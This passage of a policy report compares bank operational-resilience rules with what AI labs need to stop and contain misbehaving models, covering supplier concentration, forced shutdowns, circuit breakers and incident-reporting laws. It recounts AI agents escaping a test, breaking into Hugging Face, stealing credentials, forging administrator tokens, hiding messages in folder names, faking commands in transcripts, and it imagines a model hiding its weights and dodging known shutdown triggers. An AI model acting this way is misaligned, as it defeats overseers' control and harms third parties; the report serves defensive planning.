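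The 53% applies to a small share of firms' AI systems. Firms rated about 7% of their systems as highly important in 2026, down from 16% in 2024. Systems that were both highly important and supplied from outside therefore made up about 3.7% of the total (53% of 7%), down from 5.6%. The number of highly important systems still rose, because firms now use far more AI.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put the three largest model suppliers at 44% of all the model suppliers that firms reported. That figure is two years old, which is a long time in this market. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 76% of its industry respondents used OpenAI, 57% Google, 35% Anthropic and 15% DeepSeek.

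Those four percentages add up to 183%, so the average respondent used at least 1.8 suppliers. Many financial firms evidently already have a second supplier. But OpenAI supplies three quarters of respondents, and a fault in one of its main models could affect a large part of the industry on the same day.

Firms also know much less about the models they buy than the ones they build. In the 2026 UK survey, 77% of firms reported deep knowledge of their own AI systems, but only 24% reported it for systems from outside. The survey also found that 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts, much as TSB had in 2018.

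### Three ways to depend on a shared supplier

| Who depends on whom | What can go wrong | When a second supplier helps |
|---|---|---|
| Banks on labs | The lab's service stops | When the bank has practised switching |
| Labs on cloud and software suppliers | Several labs' models stop together, or a lab can't stop its own agents without outside help | When the two labs don't share the supplier that failed |
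| Many users on one model | The model keeps running and makes the same mistake for everybody | When the other model doesn't share the flaw |

The second row deserves more attention than it gets. Labs rent many of their computers and run other people's software, including the package service through which OpenAI's agents escaped in July. The UK rules on supply chains could be adapted for this fairly easily. A lab would list the suppliers it needs to run a model and those it needs to stop one. The second list might include the company that hosts a rented server, as in the Friday-night exercise. The lab should agree in advance whom to call there and how that person will know the request is genuine.

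The Prudential Regulation Authority accepts that relying on fewer suppliers can sometimes make firms more resilient, presumably because a large supplier can afford better engineers and more backup. It may also help with containment, since a lab that runs its agents on one cloud has only one company to call.

### Why a second supplier may not be enough

Suppose a bank can use either of two labs' models, and each is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If the outages are unrelated, both models will be down together for only about 13 minutes a year:

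0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.22 hours

Suppose a tenth of each model's downtime comes from a cloud provider that both labs rent from. Those 4.4 hours affect both models at once, so the bank has neither model for about 4.6 hours a year in total. That is about 20 times what it expected when it signed the second contract, though still far less than 44 hours. These figures are illustrative, but a shared cloud provider is quite likely, because three companies hold 79% of reported cloud relationships.

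Shared flaws are harder to notice, because neither model looks broken. Suppose a bank uses one lab's model to prepare payments and another lab's model to check them, and each gets 1% of payments wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 10 payments in every 100,000. If the second model shares half of the first's mistakes, both will be wrong on 500.

Models from different labs could easily share mistakes, since they learn from much of the same text. Two products may also run on the same model without the bank knowing. Bryan Zhang warns in the foreword to *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) that varied suppliers can hide reliance on the same infrastructure, models and login services. The paper is research by the Dubai Financial Services Authority and a partner organisation, not official guidance.

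A bank can test for some shared weaknesses before it needs the backup model. It could give both models the same few thousand difficult cases and count the mistakes they have in common. It could also ask each software supplier which model it uses and which cloud provider hosts that model. Neither check would reveal a tendency that appears only in rare conditions, such as stealing passwords when a task is impossible, so a bank shouldn't treat a second model as a guarantee against misbehaviour.

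### A forced shutdown

This hypothetical example is original analysis. One weekday morning, a lab learns that its most popular model has begun misusing customers' passwords. The lab withdraws the model for all users at once.

Direct customers lose access to the model within minutes. So do people who use other companies' software built on it, some of whom have never heard of the model. The lab's own staff also lose access, just as they start to investigate.

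In British finance, the immediate damage would probably be moderate, because most banks would lose a tool that helps staff rather than a service to the public. In the 2026 survey, 80% of the firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, mostly to support people's decisions. Only 46% had agents that could carry out actions within set rules, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to let agents make payments, execute trades or approve customer outcomes within a year.

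Losing these tools could disrupt the banks' engineers more. Operations and IT accounted for about 31% of reported AI systems, more than any other area, and coding agents were among the most common kinds. If a bank had another technical fault that day, its staff would have to repair it without tools they had come to rely on. Dependence on critical suppliers is a high or severe concern for 40% of respondents now, and 63% expected it to be one within one to three years.

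Each customer then has to find a substitute.

| Fallback | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An older model from the same lab | The lab can run it on the computers that the withdrawn model was using | It may have the same flaw |
| Another lab's model | It is less likely to have the same flaw | That lab may not have room for everybody |
| The bank's own staff | They don't depend on any lab | Too few of them may still know the work |
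| Waiting | It needs almost no preparation | Some work can't wait |

Capacity is easy to overlook, because a backup that works well for one bank can fail when every bank uses it. Suppose three labs handle 40%, 35% and 25% of all requests, and each could handle 15% more than it does now. If the largest shuts down its model, the other two can absorb requests equal to 9% of the total (15% of 60%), which is less than a quarter of the largest lab's share. The rest of its customers will get slow answers, or none, from the backup supplier they have paid for. Zhang makes the related point that measures protecting one institution from a cyberattack can add up to a larger disruption across many.

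A bank can therefore best deal with the capacity problem by switching to the lab's own older model, and with a shared flaw by switching to another lab's model. A bank with an important service might want both options. It could start by moving its most urgent work to the other lab's model, then move the rest to the older model once the lab has checked it. Labs could help by telling customers in advance which models they would offer in an emergency and how much capacity each would have.

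### Work that an agent leaves unfinished

An agent that stops may leave a job half done, whereas when an ordinary chatbot stops, the user loses an answer. The Dubai Financial Services Authority says recovery includes finishing that work, reconciling the results and testing whether the recovery can be trusted. Its paper defines trusted recovery as restoring important operations with confidence in the systems, data, identities and transaction records, rather than just getting the service running again.

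Suppose a bank's AI agent is paying refunds to 200 customers, and the lab withdraws the model when the agent has paid 120 of them but recorded only 110 payments. If another agent takes over and relies on the records, it will pay 10 customers twice, and if it starts again from the beginning, it will pay all 120 twice.

The usual protection is to give every refund its own number and have the payment system reject any refund whose number it has already processed. The bank can then safely rerun the whole list. This works only if the payment system stores the numbers itself, where the agent can't access them. Before restarting, staff should also compare the agent's records with the money that left the account.

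Banks have long done this kind of reconciliation, since any computer can fail halfway through a batch. A misbehaving model makes it harder because the bank can't let the agent finish what it was doing, as it might during a planned shutdown, and can't assume that the finished part is correct. In the refund example, staff would have to check all 120 payments, not just the 10 without records. They would also have to cancel every password the agent held.

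How much checking a bank has to do after a shutdown depends mostly on how it set up the agent. In *Operational resilience group publishes guidance for firms using frontier AI systems*, Simmonds (2026) summarises British industry guidance that firms should design agents to "fail safely" and should monitor them for unexpected behaviour. For the refund agent, failing safely could mean working in batches of ten and starting a new batch only when the last one matches the bank's records. A sudden stop would then leave the bank with at most ten refunds to check, provided the agent had been behaving properly until then.

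### Can banks stop or replace a model?

A bank can stop sending work to a model and cancel the access it gave the model, but unlike a lab, it can't switch the model off for everyone else. Many banks may not be able to do even that quickly. Crosman (2026), in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, covers a survey of American bankers by the information company Wolters Kluwer, but the headline overstates the result. Wolters Kluwer asked 230 people where their bank was least prepared for AI risks, and 72% chose either kill switches or reporting AI failures to regulators. The answers point to a weak spot, but they don't show how many banks lack a switch, because a bank could have a working one and still be less prepared here than elsewhere.

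Evidence on replacing models is more encouraging. OpenAI supplied the technology for half of the AI uses at the world's 50 largest banks one year and a third the next, according to figures from the benchmarking company Evident in Computer Weekly's *Banks reduce reliance on OpenAI as strategies mature*. Anthropic and Google gained share, so big banks can work with several labs. But the shift took a year, and part of it may reflect new projects that started with other suppliers rather than existing projects that switched. Replacing a model in an afternoon takes different skills, which banks would have to practise.

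*U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about kill switches and AI suppliers in routine examinations. In late 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework called "Super Intelligence" for judging how banks use AI. One of its six pillars is whether a bank can detect, contain, recover from and remedy an AI failure while keeping its critical processes running.

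That pillar combines containment with continuity, and a forced shutdown would require both from a bank. The OCC also wants controls to depend on the consequences of a failure rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than a powerful model that only drafts documents. This approach is sensible for a bank, which decides what its agents can reach, but riskier for a lab to apply to its own models, because a powerful model may find access that nobody meant to give it.

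The framework is guidance for examiners and sets no time limit for stopping a model. In Australia, APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) sets out what the two financial regulators expect of firms and lists unintended actions by AI agents among the risks. Only about half of the British firms that answered the full 2026 survey reported monitoring their AI systems continuously, although 94% had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards.

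### Why a lab might hesitate

The more people depend on a model, the more harm a lab does by switching it off. This makes it harder to act on an uncertain alert. In simple terms, stopping the model is worthwhile if:

chance that the alert is real > harm from the shutdown ÷ harm that stopping now would prevent

Suppose an alert suggests that a model is misbehaving, and that stopping it would prevent £100 million of harm if the alert is real. If a shutdown would cost the model's users £5 million, the lab should stop it even if there is only a 6% chance that the alert is real. If the model is so widely used that a shutdown would cost £60 million, the lab needs to be more than 60% sure. It may need hours of investigation to become that sure, and the harm can grow in the meantime.

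The lab's interests probably raise the threshold further. The lab loses revenue and customers as soon as it switches the model off, while outsiders bear much of the harm if it waits. If the lab counted only half of the harm to outsiders, it would need to be twice as sure before switching the model off.

Good fallbacks reduce this problem. If customers could switch to another model and keep the cost of a shutdown to £20 million, a 20% chance would be enough. A bank that can manage without a model for a day therefore helps people who have nothing to do with the bank, because it makes it easier for the lab to shut the model down. The PRA makes banks plan for the loss of a supplier to protect banks' customers, but the same planning could also help a lab contain a dangerous model sooner. That is another argument for the first layer of the financial rules, though probably not one that regulators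 had in mind.

If only banks prepared to lose access to a model, the effect would be small, because hospitals, software companies and governments use the same models. The banks' preparations would do little to reassure a lab that was worried about cutting off an ambulance service. The lab could partly address this itself by asking customers with urgent uses to name a fallback before it gives them access.

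### If the Treasury designated a lab

Designation would give a lab several duties that the published safety frameworks leave out, including regular incident exercises and a contact whom regulators can reach outside office hours. It would also require the lab to warn its financial customers when something went wrong.

But most of these duties would not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, even if the Treasury had already designated OpenAI, because the agents were part of a test and not a service to financial firms. If they had stolen data that banks had entrusted to OpenAI through a systemic service, the break-in could have counted as a reportable incident, because the definition covers serious harm to the confidentiality of firms' data. So whether the rules cover the same misbehaviour could depend on whose data the agents happened to find.

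A broader duty might still have applied. A critical third party has to tell regulators anything it would reasonably expect them to want to know, and the Prudential Regulation Authority says this includes matters that could seriously damage the company's reputation. Its own AI agents breaking into another company would surely qualify. Regulators would at least have learned of the break-in from OpenAI, though not necessarily in time to act.

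The harder problem is that the regime exists to protect the financial system. A designated lab would have to set a maximum tolerable disruption for its model, and that limit would put pressure on it to keep the model running or restore it quickly. Regulators could add to the pressure, because they worry that a sudden loss of service could damage confidence in banks. Nothing in their statement suggests they would ask a lab to keep a dangerous model running, but their formal objective doesn't mention outsiders such as Hugging Face.

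A lab would therefore also need a containment limit, and a clear rule that this limit takes priority over the limit on disruption. The details would fit naturally under the duty to prepare for a service to end unexpectedly. The lab and its financial customers could agree beforehand that the lab may withdraw a model without notice in an emergency, and decide which fallback it will offer and who will check the agents' unfinished work.

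## Can resilience planning cover a loss of control that cannot be undone?

A lab can promise to withdraw a model only if it will still be able to do so. In a full loss of control, the lab can't withdraw the model, and bank regulators did not write their rules for anything like that.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (2022) does not require a bank to stay within its impact tolerances in scenarios that are implausible or worse than severe, because it thinks that would be disproportionate. The standard is higher for financial market infrastructures, such as the payment systems and clearing houses that other firms rely on. The Authority and its fellow regulators proposed that these plan for scenarios that are "extreme" but still plausible.

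The exemption is reasonable for a bank. A bank can't keep payments running through a national power cut, but other organisations are responsible for restoring power, and the bank can reopen when they succeed. With AI, the exempt scenarios are the ones many people worry about most. Full loss of control has never happened, so a lab could call any version of it implausible. It is also unclear who would take over if the lab failed to regain control.

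### Gruetzemacher's taxonomy

Gruetzemacher's analysis begins roughly at the point where the bank rules no longer apply. He uses the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s definition of loss of control, in which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible, and treats these as two separate problems. If regaining control is impossible, a response plan is useless, and only work done beforehand can help. If it is extremely costly, people need a plan to contain the system, remove the threat and recover.

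He then divides the costly cases by cause. In an accidental loss of control, no AI system is trying to escape. For example, agents might react to one another faster than people can follow, or compete for electricity or money until it runs out. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately works against human control.

The automatic circuit breakers that Gruetzemacher recommends for accidents should be quick to reset, because the trouble should stop once they break the connections that feed it. Each of the escalating measures he prefers against an adversary stays in place until people have verified that it is safe to lift. Both kinds of response come in three classes:

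| Class | Circuit breakers for accidents | Escalating measures against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0: affects one data centre at most | Automatic kill switches, isolation, compulsory human checks | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against the system |
| 1: restricts important infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Cutting networks, denying the system computing power |
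| 2: shuts down critical infrastructure | Coordinated shutdowns across countries | Shutting off power and factories, despite catastrophic side effects |

Class 2 measures could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are generally a bad idea for these measures because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

The taxonomy helps match the response to the problem, but it includes some cases that fit poorly. Class 0 includes incidents that a developer can stop easily, although the definition requires regaining control to be extremely costly. The accidental category includes society's gradual dependence on AI, which the Safety Report sets aside and which no circuit breaker would fix.

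Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he does not explain how to tell which kind of incident is happening. The July 2026 break-in had features of both kinds. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents started working together without anyone planning it, which looks accidental, but they also kept getting around the controls meant to stop them.

He suggests moving up a class when the incident's damage exceeds the damage that the stronger measures would cause. This is sensible if it refers to damage still to come, but officials who apply it to damage already done will act too late. Suppose an incident has done $1 billion of damage, the total doubles every day, and a network shutdown would cost $10 billion and take a day to arrange. If officials order the shutdown immediately, the total cost is $12 billion. If they wait until the damage reaches $10 billion, a little over three days later, the damage will reach $20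 billion before the shutdown takes effect, for a total of $30 billion.

### Why the cause has to go first

After containment, people will be under pressure to turn everything back on, which is dangerous while the threat remains.

Gruetzemacher's most dramatic example is a model that hides pieces of its weights on consumer devices, along with a small program that follows the news and restarts the model when officials seem to be relaxing the shutdown. Gruetzemacher concedes that a model scattered like this might run extremely slowly, and nobody has seen a model hide and restart itself this way.

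A milder incident on 19 July required no such planning. Agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in a software cache, including a signing key and code for forging login tokens. They used it to give themselves administrator access again. Stopping the earlier agents would not have prevented this, because their tools were still in the cache.

A model can also retain habits. Before OpenAI's repairs in early July, its agents left each other messages in files. Afterwards, they began writing messages in folder names instead. The underlying model had been training while the earlier message board existed, so it may have learned that leaving messages for other agents works.

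OpenAI was much more thorough after 20 July. Its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages, and began rebuilding the compromised systems. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the prototype and the models derived from it. It now decides for each type of work whether models can be used again, and under what restrictions.

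That resembles Gruetzemacher's advice to restart systems in a "safe mode", with limited functions, until people have verified that the threat is gone. He says that replacing the affected hardware or leaving the shutdown in place indefinitely would be surer, but doubts that anyone would choose either short of a near-existential disaster. For an ordinary incident, a lab should at least know what caused the behaviour and what the agents left behind before it restarts anything.

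### Faults that fight back

An adversarial AI system might stop engineers from repairing it, which the faulty scheduler at RBS in 2012 did not do, so some people would conclude that bank planning is of little use against such a system.

Banks also plan for hackers, who hide, return through forgotten accounts and try to destroy backups. CBEST tests defenders against people who are trying to outwit them. A cyberattack is therefore the closest banking comparison for an adversarial AI model. The FCA found that many firms would struggle to stay within their tolerances after a severe cyberattack.

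A model may also be harder to remove than a hacker. A bank can try to lock an intruder out, but a misbehaving model may be running in thousands of copies on the lab's own computers, and staff may be relying on it to investigate. It might also have learned the response plan. If a lab pauses agents after three blocked attempts, a model that has learned this can stop after two. A lab should therefore keep exact triggers out of its models' training data and any files its agents can read.

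Gruetzemacher's principle for circuit breakers also helps here. If something interferes with the breaker, the system should disconnect by default. For example, a lab could make every agent stop unless a separate system renews its permission every five minutes. An agent that cut itself off from that system would then stop. It could try to forge the permission, as OpenAI's agents forged administrator tokens, so the lab would have to keep the signing key on hardware that the agents can't reach. Gruetzemacher proposes something similar for robots, which would need regular authorisation from equipment under human control.

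These defences are much less useful once a model is running on someone else's computers, because rehearsal would not give a lab control over a copy it cannot find.

### Harm that money cannot repair

Banks can often repair harm with money. Lloyd's Market Association's *Indicators of Harm* (2025), a scale for judging harm to insurance customers, classifies a problem that the firm has fixed and paid compensation for as only an "inconvenience", even if the customer is still unhappy. RBS and TSB together paid more than £100 million in redress. But money doesn't repair everything, and a family that loses a house because a payment failed may never get that house back.

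Some AI harms are easy to repair or compensate. If a bookkeeping agent sends a payment to the wrong company, its developer can refund the customer. People can also replace stolen passwords. A data leak is harder to repair, because the victim can never be sure that every copy has been deleted. In July one of OpenAI's agents downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a Hugging Face user's account. Stolen model weights pose the same problem on a larger scale. No payment can reverse a death, and after a large enough disaster, the developer might not have the money to compensate people.

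A lab should therefore sort harms by whether anyone can reverse them, as well as by size. A tolerance of 64 affected accounts might be defensible if the owners only have to change their passwords, but not if an agent could publish their medical records. The lab would have to prevent publication by checking the agent's actions in advance.

### Resolution plans, trading halts and reactor shutdowns

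Other industries have tools for cases where ordinary recovery plans are not enough. Three of them give authority to different people:

| Tool | What triggers it | Who decides | What a lab could copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank resolution plan | A bank is failing or likely to fail, and other action is unlikely to save it | The authorities, not the bank | A plan for outsiders to take charge of its models |
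| Market-wide trading halt | The S&P 500 share index falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | Nobody at the time; exchanges set the rule and the SEC approves it | Automatic pauses at limits set in advance |
| Emergency reactor shutdown | Sensors detect dangerous conditions, or operators see a problem | The automatic system or the operators on duty | A stop that either a monitor or the on-call engineer can trigger |

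A resolution plan prepares for the failure of a whole bank. The aim is to close, sell or restructure the bank while protecting the services that the economy needs. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) judges whether the bank is failing, and the Bank of England judges whether anything else is likely to save it. The PRA also tells banks to consider the economic functions listed in its resolution guidance when they choose their important business services.

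A lab's resolution plan would specify who takes custody of the weights, who keeps the monitors running, and which customers most need a replacement model. This would be valuable if the lab went bankrupt or its managers could no longer run it safely. However, the plan can only transfer control that somebody still has, so it would not help against a model that had copied itself elsewhere.

Trading halts are closer to what Gruetzemacher means by a circuit breaker. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) explains that a 7% or 13% market fall stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes late in the day, and a 20% fall stops it until the next day. A 7% fall triggered a halt four times in March 2020. More than 9,000 stocks stopped trading on time, although exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 options trades that went through anyway. The SEC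 concluded that the halts had worked as designed and did not appear to have harmed the market, but it called the evidence that they calmed the market "not conclusive". An automatic pause gives people useful time to think, but they still need a plan for using it.

The history of these halts also shows how triggers go out of date. In 1997 a drop of only 4.5% stopped trading because the rule used a fixed number of points. Regulators then changed to percentages, starting at 10%. In the "flash crash" of May 2010 the market fell 9% and rebounded without triggering a halt, so regulators lowered the first trigger to 7%. A lab that paused agents after a fixed number of actions per hour would have to revise the number as its models got faster.

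Market-wide halts don't stop a fault at a single company. In late July 2012, the American broker Knight Capital began installing new trading software on its eight servers but missed one. On 1 August, old code on that server began sending orders without limit. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight lost more than $460 million on the shares it bought and sold in about 45 minutes. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

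Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. It also had no procedure for halting the system. SiliconANGLE (2013) reports that staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there as well. Knight faced no adversary and lost only money, so this should have been an easy case. A lab's containment limit would be just as useless if nobody connected it to an off switch, and rolling back a model before understanding the fault could make things worse.

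Nuclear reactors can be shut down faster. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*, an emergency shutdown inserts all the control rods within seconds, whether the automatic system or an operator triggers it. A common design uses four sensors to detect each danger, such as low water, so that one faulty sensor doesn't shut down a reactor that is working normally.

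A lab could combine its monitors in the same way. Suppose each of four monitors raises a false alarm on 1% of days. If any one of them can stop the model, the lab will have about 14 false shutdowns a year. If two have to agree, it will have about one every four and a half years. Requiring two to agree means missing more real incidents, but fairly few. If each monitor catches 80% of real incidents, at least one will catch 99.8% of them and at least two will catch 97%. These figures assume that the monitors make unrelated mistakes. Four copies of one AI model would tend to miss the same things, so the lab should use different kinds of monitor.

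Shutting down a reactor doesn't make it safe immediately, because the fuel keeps producing heat. *Event Notification Report for February 15, 2024* (2024), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes an automatic shutdown at the Callaway plant from about full power. The control rods went in fully, but the plant still had to remove the remaining heat. The NRC treats roughly the first 36 hours after such an event as the short-term phase of a safe shutdown. A lab that has stopped its agents similarly has to deal with any passwords they stole and any programs they left running, so its staff need a plan for the following days as well as the first hour.

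### Prevention or resilience?

The usual argument for more work on resilience is that prevention sometimes fails. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that labs' safety policies implicitly assume it won't. Even prevention that works 99% of the time is unlikely to contain every failure, and institutions that haven't prepared a response have nothing to fall back on. Mengesha thinks companies neglect resilience because they would bear the cost while everyone shares the benefit.

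Gruetzemacher also makes the political argument that governments can strengthen infrastructure without slowing AI development or waiting for researchers to solve alignment. Officials would also be more willing to order a drastic shutdown if they knew people could survive it. He suggests that this might even deter an AI system from trying to take control, but that is more speculative, because a system that knew this might instead hide for longer.

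On the other side, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare AI disasters to fires and say they are more interested in fire-resistant buildings than in fire escapes. China divides emergency management into four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. The safety policies that Zhang and colleagues propose are based on capability thresholds and mainly serve the first two phases. They don't argue against planning for response and recovery, but their priorities make sense for a disaster that few people would survive.

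The two sides disagree less than their labels suggest. One of Gruetzemacher's resilience measures would ensure that people can always shut down power plants by hand, in a way no hacker can block. Most people would call that prevention, since engineers would have to build the manual shutdown before anything went wrong.

A stronger objection to recovery planning is that it may encourage recklessness. A lab with an impressive response plan might release a model it would otherwise have held back, much as a bank that expects a rescue may take bigger risks. OpenAI's quick repair and restart in early July is arguably an example.

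Labs have released powerful models while publishing very little about how they would stop them, so a lack of recovery plans doesn't seem to make them cautious. Financial penalties for recklessness would probably work better. Bank resolution is partly meant to do this by making shareholders and creditors bear losses before taxpayers do. Mengesha proposes that companies declare in advance what would trigger a response, and put up money that they would lose if they failed to act.

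How much effort each approach deserves depends on how bad the irreversible cases are. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of escaping, and a tenth of escapes cannot be reversed. If a reversible escape causes 1 unit of harm and an irreversible one causes 1,000, the expected harm is 10.09 units, of which reversible escapes account for 0.09.

| Improvement | Expected harm it removes |
|---|---|
| Recovering perfectly from every ordinary escape | 0.09 units |
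| Preventing a tenth of all escapes | About 1 unit |
| Containing a fifth of the irreversible escapes while people still can | About 2 units |

With these illustrative numbers, better recovery hardly changes the total, but early containment can matter as much as prevention if somebody notices the escape in time. Mengesha can therefore call for more resilience and still accept that prevention matters most for existential risk.

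Labs are best placed to do that early work. Gruetzemacher expects that, without significant regulation, they will be the only ones able to stop an adversarial AI system before the response has to extend beyond a single data centre. He wants them to write their own incident plans and build circuit breakers now. A lab could reasonably consider those plans when deciding whether to release a model, but only for harm that it could reverse or stop in time.

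## Who could require and check such plans at AI labs?

A lab that writes its own incident plan can ignore or quietly drop it. Banks have less freedom because boards and supervisors check their plans, and regulators can fine the bank and its managers. The AI laws passed so far mostly require developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents.

### What makes banks comply

A bank's board has to approve the list of important business services, the impact tolerances and a written self-assessment, and review all three regularly. Between them, the directors must know enough to challenge the managers, though the Prudential Regulation Authority doesn't expect every director to be a technical expert.

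One senior manager at a bank is normally responsible for operational resilience. If the bank has a chief of operations, that person has overall responsibility for the resilience policies and reports to the board. A bank may divide this responsibility only if the division reflects how the bank is actually organised, and the PRA doesn't expect more than three people to share it. A rule like this could have helped OpenAI in early July 2026, when the leaders handling an outage didn't know that agents had built a message board on the service that failed.

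The self-assessment gives supervisors specific claims to challenge. In it, the bank explains why it chose each service and tolerance, how it mapped its resources and which scenarios it tested. It must also name the scenarios in which it would exceed a tolerance and justify how long it will take to repair each weakness. If the bank says a repair will take eighteen months, for example, a supervisor can ask why it can't be done in six.

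The PRA's power to impose fines comes from general financial law, which also lets it fine individuals. Its resilience statement doesn't mention fines. In April 2023, for example, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer during the bank's failed 2018 migration, £81,620 after a 30% discount for settling.

The PRA punished Abarca for not taking reasonable steps, not simply because the system failed. That would be a good standard for AI labs too. A lab executive who had given on-call staff the authority to stop a model, and had tested that they could do it, would probably not be punished even if a model escaped, whereas one who had never asked whether staff could stop it would be at risk of punishment.

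The case also shows how slow this kind of enforcement is. Five years passed between the migration and the fine, and a lab would have replaced its models several times by then. The case did not involve an impact tolerance, because the rules on impact tolerances took effect only in 2022.

### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 at the start of the same year. Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

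| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Developers that sign it and offer the most capable models in the EU |
| Reporting deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
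| Independent audit | No | No | No general audit, but outside evaluators normally test the models |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists the revenue threshold, deadline and fine in New York's law. The state is putting its AI oversight office inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks.

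Illinois's law also applies to large frontier developers but, unlike the other two states' laws, it requires audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028. The auditors will presumably check whether a lab has followed its own safety policy. If so, they could check a containment limit only at a lab that had set one.

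The California and New York laws and the EU code don't require a lab to set a maximum containment time or rehearse stopping a model. California's SB 53 comes closest, because it requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A lab could meet that requirement with a few paragraphs of the kind OpenAI already publishes.

The state fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the $500 million threshold. The EU's 3% fine would be $15 million for the same company. TSB, a medium-sized bank, paid £48.65 million in fines.

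### When loss of control counts as an incident

Stix and colleagues point out that SB 53 includes loss of control among its critical safety incidents. But loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent copied itself to a thousand rented servers and nobody was hurt, the lab might not have to report it as loss of control.

SB 53 has another category that fits AI agents better, covering a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to bring it out and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. New York's final text follows California's closely.

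The EU code requires developers to assess and reduce the risk of loss of control. But its reporting deadlines depend on the resulting harm, such as a death or a serious cybersecurity breach.

A bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal instead defines loss of control too broadly. As Stix and colleagues quote it, the definition includes an AI system that operates "beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". The Hugging Face break-in would count, but so would a coding agent that edited the wrong file. The loose definition does limited damage in this bill, which would only have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely such scenarios are. In a law that required reports, it would make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones.

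For planning, the useful trigger lies somewhere between these. A lab could report any unauthorised action a model takes outside the systems it was meant to use, whether or not anyone was hurt. Containment time starts at roughly the moment of that action.

### The July incident under each deadline

OpenAI's staff concluded on 20 July that their own agents were probably behind the break-in at Hugging Face. That is the fairest date from which to count the reporting deadlines, because California's period starts when the developer discovers the incident and the EU code's starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. New York's 72 hours would have started at about the same time.

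The alternative date is 27 June, when responders traced network scanning to OpenAI's hacking test and let the test continue.

| Rule | Report due if the clock started on 27 June | Report due if it started on 20 July | Would the rule have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | 12 July | 4 August | Arguably, under the deception category |
| New York, 72 hours | 30 June | 23 July | No, not yet in force |
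| EU code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 July | 25 July | Unclear for a model still under test |

The Illinois law was not in force either.

OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July, so it could easily have met all three deadlines if they had started the day before. But the main problem in July was the delay before discovery, and a reporting deadline that starts at discovery can't shorten that delay.

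If the deadlines had run from 27 June, the New York and EU reports would have been due more than a week before the agents stole their first credentials from Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. California's would have been due on 12 July. But nothing OpenAI knew on 27 June clearly met any of the laws' definitions, because the responders had seen agents misusing the company's own network and nobody was hurt. The laws therefore probably wouldn't have required a report when there was the best chance to prevent the break-in.

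SB 53 covers internal testing, because its definition of a critical safety incident isn't limited to released models. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law makes an exception for tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, so the exception probably wouldn't have applied. The commands that agents faked in their transcripts look like deception, though OpenAI could argue that they changed little. The dispute would then be over whether the faked commands showed a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe, which is hard to settle without an agreed way to estimate that risk.

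The EU position is less clear. Under the code, developers should track serious incidents over a model's whole life, but the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Most of the July activity came from a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so the exemption may cover it.

The reports also go to public authorities, such as California's Office of Emergency Services, and not to the people whose systems an agent has entered. So OpenAI could have filed every report on time and still left the Australian government uninformed for three months.

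### Britain's proposed powers

The UK has no law on frontier AI safety, but a cybersecurity bill may soon provide part of one. The UK's AI minister told Parliament on 12 October that the government was considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could protect against loss of control (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He raised the possibility of a system for identifying and reporting near misses. Such a system could have caught the events of 27 June, which the American and European rules would probably have missed.

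The government tabled an amendment a week later, on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and consultation with industry will follow.

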